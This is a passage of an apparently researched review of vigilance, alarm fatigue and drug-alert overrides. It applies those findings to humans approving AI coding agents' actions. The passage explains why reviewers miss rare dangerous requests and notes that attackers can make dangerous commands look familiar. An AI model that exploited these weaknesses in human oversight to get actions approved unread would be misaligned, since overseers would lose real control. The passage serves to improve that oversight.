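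Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems, and *The vigilance decrement* also criticizes it for ignoring large parts of the earlier research. One example is Jane Mackworth and Taylor's result, because most of their conditions produced many false alarms and a criterion cannot shift in a forced choice. But the argument does fit some newer data. In a large 2021 study, discrimination seemed to decline only among people whose false alarm rate was already close to zero.

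McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the causes better by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people responded at each strength, early and late in the watch. A stricter criterion shifts the curve, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Weaker discrimination flattens it, because responses depend less on the signal's strength. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people miss even the most obvious targets during a lapse. They found all three changes. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method reliably found only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

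There is good evidence that people become more reluctant to report targets and that their attention lapses more often. In some tasks they also seem to get worse at telling targets from non-targets, but researchers disagree about how many. Anthropic's testers missed many obvious dangers, and lapses or a habit of approving everything would explain this better than poor discrimination, which is an unlikely cause.

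### Effort, boredom and expectation

One explanation for the stricter criterion is learning rather than tiredness. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that observers tend to begin by reporting more signals than there are, then cut back until their reports roughly match the true number. On this account, people start out expecting too many targets, and part of the decline comes from correcting that expectation. Someone new to an AI agent may adjust in the same way, checking every command in the first week and then checking less after finding that almost nothing is wrong.

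Other explanations differ on whether watching is too easy or too hard. Some psychologists think repetition makes people mindless, so that they respond without paying attention. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at a rate of 20 parts a minute. One part in twenty was damaged. Half the students pressed a key to reject each damaged part. The other half pressed a key to accept each good part and did nothing when they saw a damaged one, a routine meant to encourage mindlessness.

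Detection declined in both groups, and both rated the work as very demanding, far more demanding than other students rated sorting cards. Grier and colleagues conclude that people were making an effort and running out of capacity, rather than letting their attention drift. The ratings don't quite rule out drifting, because people whose minds often wandered might still find it exhausting to try to concentrate on a dull task.

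Pressing a key for every good item is close to what people do at an approval gate, so the smaller drop in detection in that group is mildly encouraging. But those students also wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group. Failing to press the key counted as a rejection, so some of these errors may have been moments of inattention, which at an approval gate would leave the agent waiting rather than reject its action.

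### A million mammograms

Findings like Mackworth's led to rules about breaks. Guidance for cervical screening in England called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules limit continuous viewing of airport baggage to 20 or 30 minutes. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that only four of 608 vigilance studies in the medical database Medline had examined people doing real work. They added a fifth, which was much larger than most laboratory experiments.

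The data came from a trial at 46 English breast screening centres, where 360 experts examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found within three years, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as detected ones. For each decision, they counted how many women's mammograms the expert had examined since their last break, defined as 20 minutes without entering a decision.

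As experts read through 200 women's mammograms, which took most of them more than two hours, their cancer detection showed no statistically significant fall. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% by the 100th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. Their average time per woman also fell, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts become more accurate as a session goes on, because they raise fewer false alarms and find as many cancers.

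The evidence for the drop in recalls is strong. In part of the trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went along, so the drop didn't occur because the early cases were more suspicious. Recalls also fell in sessions of every length, so the drop can't be explained by faster or less cautious experts working longer.

The study's results are consistent with no loss in cancer detection, but they don't rule out a loss that patients would care about. For every five further women examined, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. If the central estimate were right, then among every 1,000 women examined at the end of a long session rather than the start, experts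 would recall 14 fewer and find about 0.6 fewer cancers.

The English results are similar to those of an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, in which detected cancers fell by 5% and false positives by 19% over the first 100 cases. In England, the central estimate over 100 women is a fall of about 4% in detected cancers, and recalls fell by 21%. Only the Norwegian decline in detected cancers was statistically significant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that detected cancers fell more in Norway because radiologists there read faster and use a different threshold for recall, but the two declines may differ little. The Norwegian study is weaker evidence because it did not count missed cancers and couldn't rule out that radiologists set difficult cases aside for later.

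In signal detection terms, the English experts' d′ stayed about the same while their criterion became stricter, meaning that they needed stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman. Broadbent and Gregory had found the same pattern in the laboratory. The English experts recall many women whose mammograms show only slight signs of cancer, so the women they stop recalling when they become stricter are mostly healthy. The same change would be more harmful in a reviewer of AI actions who already refuses almost nothing, because that reviewer would start approving actions that look quite dangerous.

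Breaks partly reversed the shift. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day and about 4.7% just after breaks of at least 20 minutes. Breaks made them more willing to recall women, even though they had learned nothing new about how rare cancer is. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise centres to let experts work without interruption for as long as they choose, which makes sense for a service worried about false positives. The same finding could support more breaks where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

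### Why experts hold up better than laboratory observers

Detection often drops a lot during laboratory watches, but the mammography studies suggest a small drop at most. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen, so an expert whose mind wanders can look again, and can take longer over a difficult image. A radar blip or a skipped step lasts only a moment, so an observer who looks away misses it.

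Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace. Their detection of simulated threats held up fairly well when the workload was low or moderate, but declined over time when bags came quickly. Letting people set their own pace may therefore help only if they have enough time to do so. In the same research, screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked caught as many threats as those who worked fixed 20-minute shifts, and they felt more engaged.

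Expertise may also help. The experts in the English study must examine mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. People with that much practice can often tell within a quarter of a second that something in an image looks wrong, so they can search faster with little loss of accuracy. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 laboratory experiment in which people who had practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline during a watch, while people doing a task that still took deliberate effort did.

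Real stakes are the least convincing explanation, even though experts presumably want to find cancer more than students want to find a dimmer light. The wartime radar operators were trained, and their own side's ships depended on them, yet they still missed submarines. They couldn't control the pace, and their targets didn't stay on the screen. These few comparisons suggest that the design of the task matters more than how much people care, but no study here has varied these conditions separately among working professionals.

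### Rare targets

A target that stays in view creates a different problem, because the searcher has to decide when to stop looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas half the displays in a standard laboratory search contain a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) were among the first to study how such rarity affects search. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in the 2005 experiments and later ones, untrained people's miss rates could reach 40% or more when targets appeared in 10% of displays or fewer.

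The same paper reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures don't show how much rarity contributes, because a faint tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to find even if it were common. The laboratory experiments are better evidence of rarity's effect, because researchers can change how often a target appears and keep everything else the same.

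People can miss a rare kind of target even when targets as a whole are not rare. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, 27 people looked for two kinds of target, one defined by colour and the other by orientation, and missed more of whichever kind was rarer at the time. By the same logic, a reviewer who often catches an agent editing the wrong file might be poorly prepared to catch one sending a password to a stranger.

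The multiple-decision model explains the effect with two thresholds. The searcher looks at one part of the display and uses a decision criterion to judge whether it contains a target. If the answer is no, a quitting threshold determines whether the searcher moves on to another part or stops and reports that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. They remain just as able to tell targets from non-targets in the parts they do look at.

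Together, the two changes can greatly reduce the catch rate. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2, who recognises 84% of dangerous actions when fresh, reads far enough to reach the dangerous part of 90% of dangerous requests. The reviewer then catches 76% of them. After weeks of harmless requests, the reviewer reads far enough only 60% of the time and needs stronger evidence before flagging an action. They now recognise 69% of the dangerous actions they reach, and the catch rate falls to 41%, although they are as skilled as before. These numbers are invented, but radiologists do miss cancers because they never look at the area around the tumour. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attribute more than a third of their missed cancers to this.

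Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply the same model to time on task, because their experts also became faster and stricter as a session went on. The model fits their data well, though they acknowledge that other explanations might also fit. If they are right, long sessions and low base rates reduce accuracy in much the same way, and someone who sees only a falling catch rate can't tell which caused it.

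The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly and adding some more common targets. Detection of rare targets increased only when they inserted short bursts with many targets and told people how they had done. This also increased false alarms, as expected if it mainly loosened the criterion. Since forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase detection, a five-second delay on the "approve" button may not make people read what they are approving.

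In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than how much it was worth, which is another reason to doubt that high stakes alone will keep a reviewer attentive.

### Decision fatigue

Approving an action is also a decision, and a separate body of research examines whether people's decisions get worse as they make more of them. According to the theory of decision fatigue, each decision takes mental effort, so people gradually fall back on whatever is easy or safe. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites the best-known examples. Israeli parole boards were more likely to grant parole early in the day and again after a lunch break. Doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts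 went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One article analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. The forecasts are more useful evidence for approval gates than the parole decisions, because they can be checked against actual earnings.

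In most of this research, cases don't arrive at random, which can bias the results. Patients who come late in the day may be sicker or more insistent, and a court may hear certain prisoners first. Researchers who analyze such data afterwards can also choose among many measures of fatigue and many possible effects. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems. They studied nurses at Sweden's national medical advice line, where callers reach whichever nurse is free, and they fixed their hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis.

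The researchers compared nurses who had worked since the morning with nurses who had just started, using calls taken while their shifts overlapped. They also compared calls taken before and after breaks during busy periods. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the urgency rating each of them used most, and would rate calls as more urgent on average. They found neither effect, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

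This is strong evidence against a general rule that decisions drift towards a default as people tire. Choosing their usual rating is nurses' closest equivalent to approving by habit, so the result is relevant to approval gates too. But Andersson and colleagues measured which rating nurses chose, not whether it was correct, and tired nurses could have made more mistakes without changing their average rating. Nurses also have to talk to every caller before choosing a rating, whereas a reviewer can approve an AI agent's action without talking to the agent.

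### How approving AI actions compares

Approval gates have something in common with both the clock test and the mammography clinic.

| | Clock test | English mammography | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay in view? | No | Yes | Yes, until the user answers |
| Who sets the pace? | The clock | The expert | The user, while the agent waits |
| How common are targets? | 0.7–1% of movements | About 1% of women | Usually unknown |
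| What do harmless cases require? | Nothing | A decision on each | A decision on each |
| Who is watching? | Air force observers | Specialists who read 5,000 or more a year | Anyone who uses the agent |

The mammography studies are in some ways the better guide here, because a request stays on the screen and the user decides when to answer. They suggest that a good reviewer who has time to read may get only slightly worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones over a couple of hours, but will need more evidence to call a request dangerous and will read faster. Incomplete reading is a bigger risk with a long script than with a short command, because a person can approve the script after reading only its first three lines.

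Other differences make the comparison too favourable to developers. Two experts examine each mammogram, and in most centres arbitration settles their disagreements, whereas a developer usually answers prompts alone. The experts also do nothing else while they read mammograms. Developers are trying to finish another task, and every second they spend reading delays the agent, so they are more like the baggage screeners when bags came quickly. Mackworth's observers did worse overall when they also had to listen for the telephone.

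Network-security analysts may have the established job most similar to reviewing AI actions. They investigate alerts about suspicious traffic one at a time, and most are false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Like approval requests, these alerts require reasoning about what a program might do, rather than noticing a dimmer light. None of the vigilance experiments described here tested that kind of judgement, so their rates of decline shouldn't be used unadjusted to estimate the decline at approval gates.

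The findings on breaks and session length probably apply to someone who works through a queue of requests from many agents, because that work is much like the watches in the experiments. Shorter shifts would do little for a developer who answers 60 prompts scattered over a working day and never watches continuously for half an hour. The rarity of dangerous requests affects both reviewers, and it may help explain why Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before a long watch could have tired them.

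## How hospital staff respond when most alarms need no action

An approval gate is more like a hospital monitor than Mackworth's task, because it interrupts the user, who then has to make a decision, whereas Mackworth's observers had to notice each target unprompted. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. A nurse then decides whether to check on the patient, who usually needs no help.

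For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors on 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 of the alarms that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, which a patient can set off by brushing their teeth, and judged 88.8% of them false.

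A false alarm signals something that isn't happening, but an accurate alarm may also need no action. Among the rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, 168 correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast heartbeat that can be fatal, but in 93% of those cases it was too brief to need treatment. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) call such alarms "nuisance" alarms and count them, along with false alarms, as non-actionable. Across the studies they reviewed, the share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 36%.

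Needless approval requests are more like nuisance alarms than false ones. The agent really did propose the command and the gate stopped it as designed, but the user has no reason to object. Reducing nuisance alarms means changing the rule for when to interrupt someone, whereas a more accurate sensor would reduce false alarms.

### Why reports of deaths can't give a rate

Some patients have died after alarms went unanswered. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical centre died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit that day recalled hearing. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue among the nurses. It may have been, but it's also possible that the nurses were out of earshot.

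In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in alarm-related "sentinel events", its term for unexpected deaths and serious injuries. It gave hospitals until 2016 to adopt policies for managing alarms. According to Paine and colleagues, the case for making this a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, databases of reported incidents and small studies.

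Incident reports can show that a problem exists, but not how often staff miss a real alarm. Calculating that rate requires the number of real alarms missed and the total number of real alarms. Hospitals report harm that someone noticed and connected with an alarm. They have less reason to report a missed alarm if the patient recovered, and nobody files a report about an alarm that a nurse answered in time. Even a complete list of deaths would therefore not provide either total. Researchers have had to watch nurses at work instead.

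### Slower responses after more needless alarms

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. They classified 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions and found that 87.1% of those in intensive care and 99.0% of those on a general ward needed no action. Inaccurate sensors were only part of the reason, since 95.4% of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care were accurate but only 1.0% needed action.

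The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
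|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The model's estimated response times doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care between the groups with the fewest and the most needless alarms. In the ward's raw data, nurses who had already had 80 or more needless alarms answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest, but left a quarter for nearly an hour or longer. That looks more like nurses answering some alarms and leaving others than like a general slowdown. But there were only 58 alarms in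 this group, and they may have come from very few patients.

The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. The sample was also atypical, because the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had been setting off the most alarms. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of them said this made them respond faster.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study that had compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The share of alarms that were false had no detectable effect on response time. The 12-second difference is far smaller than the delays in the children's hospital.

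### What made nurses faster or slower

The Philadelphia team's larger follow-up study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017), covered 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit over 551 hours. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, when the patient was on the complex care service, and when no family member was at the bedside. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, as were those who had already responded to an alarm from the same patient.

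HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives response times of 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which compounds to 2.7 times as long after seven hours.

Nurses responded to alarms that did need action in less than a minute on average. The hospital concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. This is the best evidence against the idea that they had stopped paying attention. But if actionable alarms were as rare as on the ward in the 2015 study, the average comes from only a few cases. The nurses may also have been closely watching the children who were getting worse, and might have reached them quickly without an alarm.

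### Three explanations for a slow response

Nurses may respond slowly because repeated alarms have desensitised them, so that they no longer notice the sound or feel any urgency about it. They may instead notice the alarm and reasonably judge that it is probably unimportant, or want to respond but be busy with another patient. Any of these would produce the pattern in the 2015 study, particularly as a very sick child can both set off more alarms and create more work.

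The 2017 results suggest that response times depend a good deal on nurses' judgement. Nurses went fastest to the alarms most likely to mean death, and an alarm is less worrying when a relative at the bedside can call for help. Nurses with a single patient also responded faster, which suggests that competing work affects response times too.

The effects of experience and time on shift are harder to interpret. Bonafide and colleagues treat hours on shift as a measure of physical and mental fatigue, and suggest that years of needless alarms may slow nurses more than those of the previous two hours. But experienced nurses may also have learned which alarms they can safely leave, and a nurse seven hours into a shift knows the patients better than one who has just arrived.

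At another children's hospital, observers shadowed nine nurses and asked them to think aloud about alarms. The nurses commented on 207 alarms. They heard 45 of these from outside the patient's room and went in to check on 15. Five of those 15 needed attention for a clinical problem, the patient's comfort or the monitor. The nurses gave sensible reasons for not going in, saying that the alarm had stopped quickly, that a relative or colleague was with the patient, or that they had just examined the patient.

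In many units, it makes sense for staff to wait before responding to an alarm, because it may soon stop on its own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) describes a Kenyan newborn unit where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse there who waits half a minute can avoid most trips to the bedside, although a short alarm doesn't prove that the baby was well.

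The think-aloud sessions provide little evidence about desensitisation, however. In the sessions with monitor records, nurses commented on only 175 of 483 alarms. Some of the other 308 probably went off out of earshot, since nurses twice mentioned that they couldn't hear one patient's alarm from another patient's room. But any alarms the nurses had stopped noticing would also be among the 308. Having to explain each decision probably also made the nurses think harder than usual.

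Newer evidence from Sweden also suggests that staff judge which alarms need a quick response. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than 1 second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. If staff were desensitised to alarms in general, they should have slowed down for both. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so this is weaker evidence about care than about attention.

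If 1% of alarms need action and a nurse can't tell which, answering every alarm means 99 wasted trips for each useful one. That is worthwhile only if missing a real alarm does more than 99 times as much harm as a wasted trip. Missing an alarm for a child who has stopped breathing clearly does, but the wasted trips also take the nurse away from other sick children. Nurses therefore have good reason to look for clues about which alarms to answer, but they will sometimes choose wrongly, and the result can be terrible.

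### Experiments that vary how many alarms are true

In a laboratory, researchers can make alarms false more often, which they can't do in a hospital. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran experiments in which people faced an electric shock at the end of a three-stage warning and had three minutes to protect themselves. He studied how false alarms affected both their fear and their behavior. Psychologists call the result the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them.

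In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. In a dissertation on this work, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) also reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task made a modest difference.

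Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person matches that rate by responding to a random quarter, they catch only a quarter of the problems and make the right decision 62.5% of the time. They would be right 75% of the time if they ignored every alarm, and would catch every problem if they responded to all of them. Matching may appeal to people because it feels like a compromise.

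People behave very differently when they can check whether an alarm is true. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had people run a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies while an alarm flagged faulty containers. In the first experiment, they couldn't check the alarms. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of all alarms, and another 16 responded to some and ignored others.

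In the second experiment, 80 other people could look at reliable data about the container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, although the payment scheme penalised a miss no more than a needless repair. But they did less of their other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they placed about 61 orders per block of 100 decisions, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

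A third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and still only 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80% of the alarms. A fourth added another task, which did affect how people responded. An earlier experiment by Bliss and Dunn, which Manzey and colleagues cite, found that a heavier workload can greatly strengthen the cry-wolf effect. People seem willing to spend several seconds on a check that gives them an answer, but less willing when they have too much else to do.

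These sessions were short, with about 13 minutes per block, so they can't show whether people would keep checking for months. Every participant also faced a higher share of alarms that needed action than the 1% on the children's ward.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers get alerts when two aircraft are on course to come too close together, and many of these alerts are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, reported that 62% were unnecessary for flights controlled by en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect using radar records of 495 real alerts. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

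Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these included true alerts or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, compared five facilities and also found that aircraft lost their required separation no more often where false alerts were more common.

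Air traffic controllers have an advantage over a nurse in the corridor because they are already watching the aircraft and can see a conflict developing. Much like the people in the second chemical plant experiment, they can check whether an alert is true. More than half of their alerts were true, so the study doesn't show what happens when almost none are.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report a more extreme case from West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period were false. In 229 cases, the system had tracked one aircraft as two. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply inhibited it.

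The system produced only about one of these alerts a day, so volume probably doesn't explain the controllers' behaviour, although Diack and colleagues mention the high frequency of the alerts. People may dismiss an alert because it is nearly always wrong, even if it seldom interrupts them. No accident followed, but there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence that dismissing alerts is safe.

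### Requests that almost never need refusing

When a nurse ignores an alarm, the patient goes without help, but when a user ignores an approval request, the agent waits, which is annoying but safe. The equivalent of a neglected alarm is a request that someone approves without reading, which takes about a second. An employer who monitored response times for signs of fatigue would therefore need to look for reviewers getting faster.

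The hospital evidence suggests that people who face mostly needless interruptions use clues to decide which ones deserve attention. This works fairly well for nurses because they know the patient and an alarm for a lethal rhythm usually differs from one for a loose sensor. Developers have clues too, such as a familiar command or an agent that has behaved well all week. But a dangerous command can look familiar, as the setup.py example showed, and an attacker can make it look that way. Reviewers who rely on such clues may catch most of an agent's ordinary mistakes but miss many malicious instructions.

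The Swedish results suggest that accurate severity labels could help, because staff there kept answering high-severity alarms quickly when the total number of alarms rose. A gate that shows the same box for listing files and for deleting a database lacks such labels. But if the system marked a dangerous action as minor, people would probably look at it even less carefully.

Manzey and colleagues' results offer some hope that people will keep checking requests that are usually harmless, if checking is quick and gives a clear answer. Anthropic's test gives strong reason for caution, because testers approved 86% of dangerous commands that they could have recognised just by reading them. The participants in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant task had practised with feedback, earned money for right answers and knew that at least one alarm in ten was real. Someone using a coding agent usually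 has none of these advantages and wants to get on with another task.

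## How often overridden drug alerts were real dangers

Drug alerts are easier to study than monitor alarms. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a nurse was right to leave a monitor alarm unanswered, but for a drug alert the computer records the warning, the prescriber's response and often the reason for it, and the patient's chart shows what happened next. Prescribers override most of these alerts, much as Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Researchers have reviewed patients' charts to find out how often the prescribers were wrong to do so.

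### How a drug alert works

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the system checked it against the patient's current medications, using about 5,000 drug interaction rules. For example, sildenafil (Viagra) and tamsulosin, which treats an enlarged prostate, can together cause very low blood pressure. If a doctor ordered sildenafil for a man already taking tamsulosin, a message would interrupt the order, name the interaction and often recommend what to do.

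The system had three levels of alert. If the interaction was life-threatening, the doctor could proceed only by stopping the other drug. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a listed reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". Less serious warnings appeared on the screen without interrupting the doctor.

Overriding an alert means going ahead despite a warning, so it is equivalent to approving a request at an approval gate. An appropriate override corresponds to a correct approval, and an inappropriate one to a miss. But doctors who override an alert are standing by their own order, whereas a developer is judging an agent's proposal.

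Computer logs can record an override as an acceptance, or the reverse. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many physicians dropped an order after an alert and later wrote the same prescription again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, but a simple log would record the dropped order as an accepted warning.

Doctors may also override an alert and still follow its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a trial in which some primary care doctors saw an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They overrode it 59.6% of the time, often saying they would repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. Yet they placed the recommended kinds of order more often than doctors who never saw the alert (49.9% against 34.6%). Some had apparently read the advice and acted on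 it elsewhere in the record.

### How often prescribers override alerts

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues) covered 34 studies and found override rates for interaction alerts from 55% to 98%. In the largest study, prescribers at ten American sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of all kinds of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

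The reasons prescribers select for overriding an alert don't show whether they were right to override it. According to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020), which covers ten American sites, three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides. Prescribers said they would monitor the patient or take precautions, that the interaction was not clinically significant, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. All three are reasonable, but they are also easy to click. One site offered 3 reasons and another offered 100, and many sites listed reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

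### How often the overrides were wrong

Researchers usually judge an override by having a pharmacist or physician compare the patient's chart with written criteria. Nanji and colleagues did this at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet, the American government's patient safety website (*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, 2019). They overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides the researchers judged were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

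| What the alert warned about | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 62% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Poly and colleagues report that the hospital's clinicians overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts and 68.2% of interaction alerts. Multiplying each rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives about 3 such overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 26 per 100 interaction alerts. Ranking the alerts by override rate would therefore have led the hospital to focus on allergy alerts, which clinicians were nearly always right to override.

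The result for kidney alerts doesn't hold everywhere. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a hospital with a newer record system where prescribers overrode every kidney alert. Reviewers found that 90.5% of the overrides were appropriate when the alert advised a different dose, and 76.5% when it advised avoiding the drug.

Reviewers in these studies usually agree closely with each other, but they apply the same written criteria, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear. Another hospital may use different ones. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides of drug interaction alerts that were judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

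### What happened after the override

Slight and colleagues examined the reasons doctors at 36 practices gave for overriding drug interaction alerts. The practices had already removed many unhelpful alerts, but doctors still overrode 60% of the 24,849 that appeared over three years. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The share could be higher or lower among prescribers who override alerts less often.

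An override counted as inappropriate if the two drugs together created a serious risk on the researchers' list, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The other 338 overrides counted as appropriate, but the chart supported the doctor's stated reason or showed the intended action in only 214 of them. In 121 of the 338, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but did so in only 43. If an appropriate override also had to be supported by the chart, the share of overrides counted as appropriate would fall from 68% to 43%.

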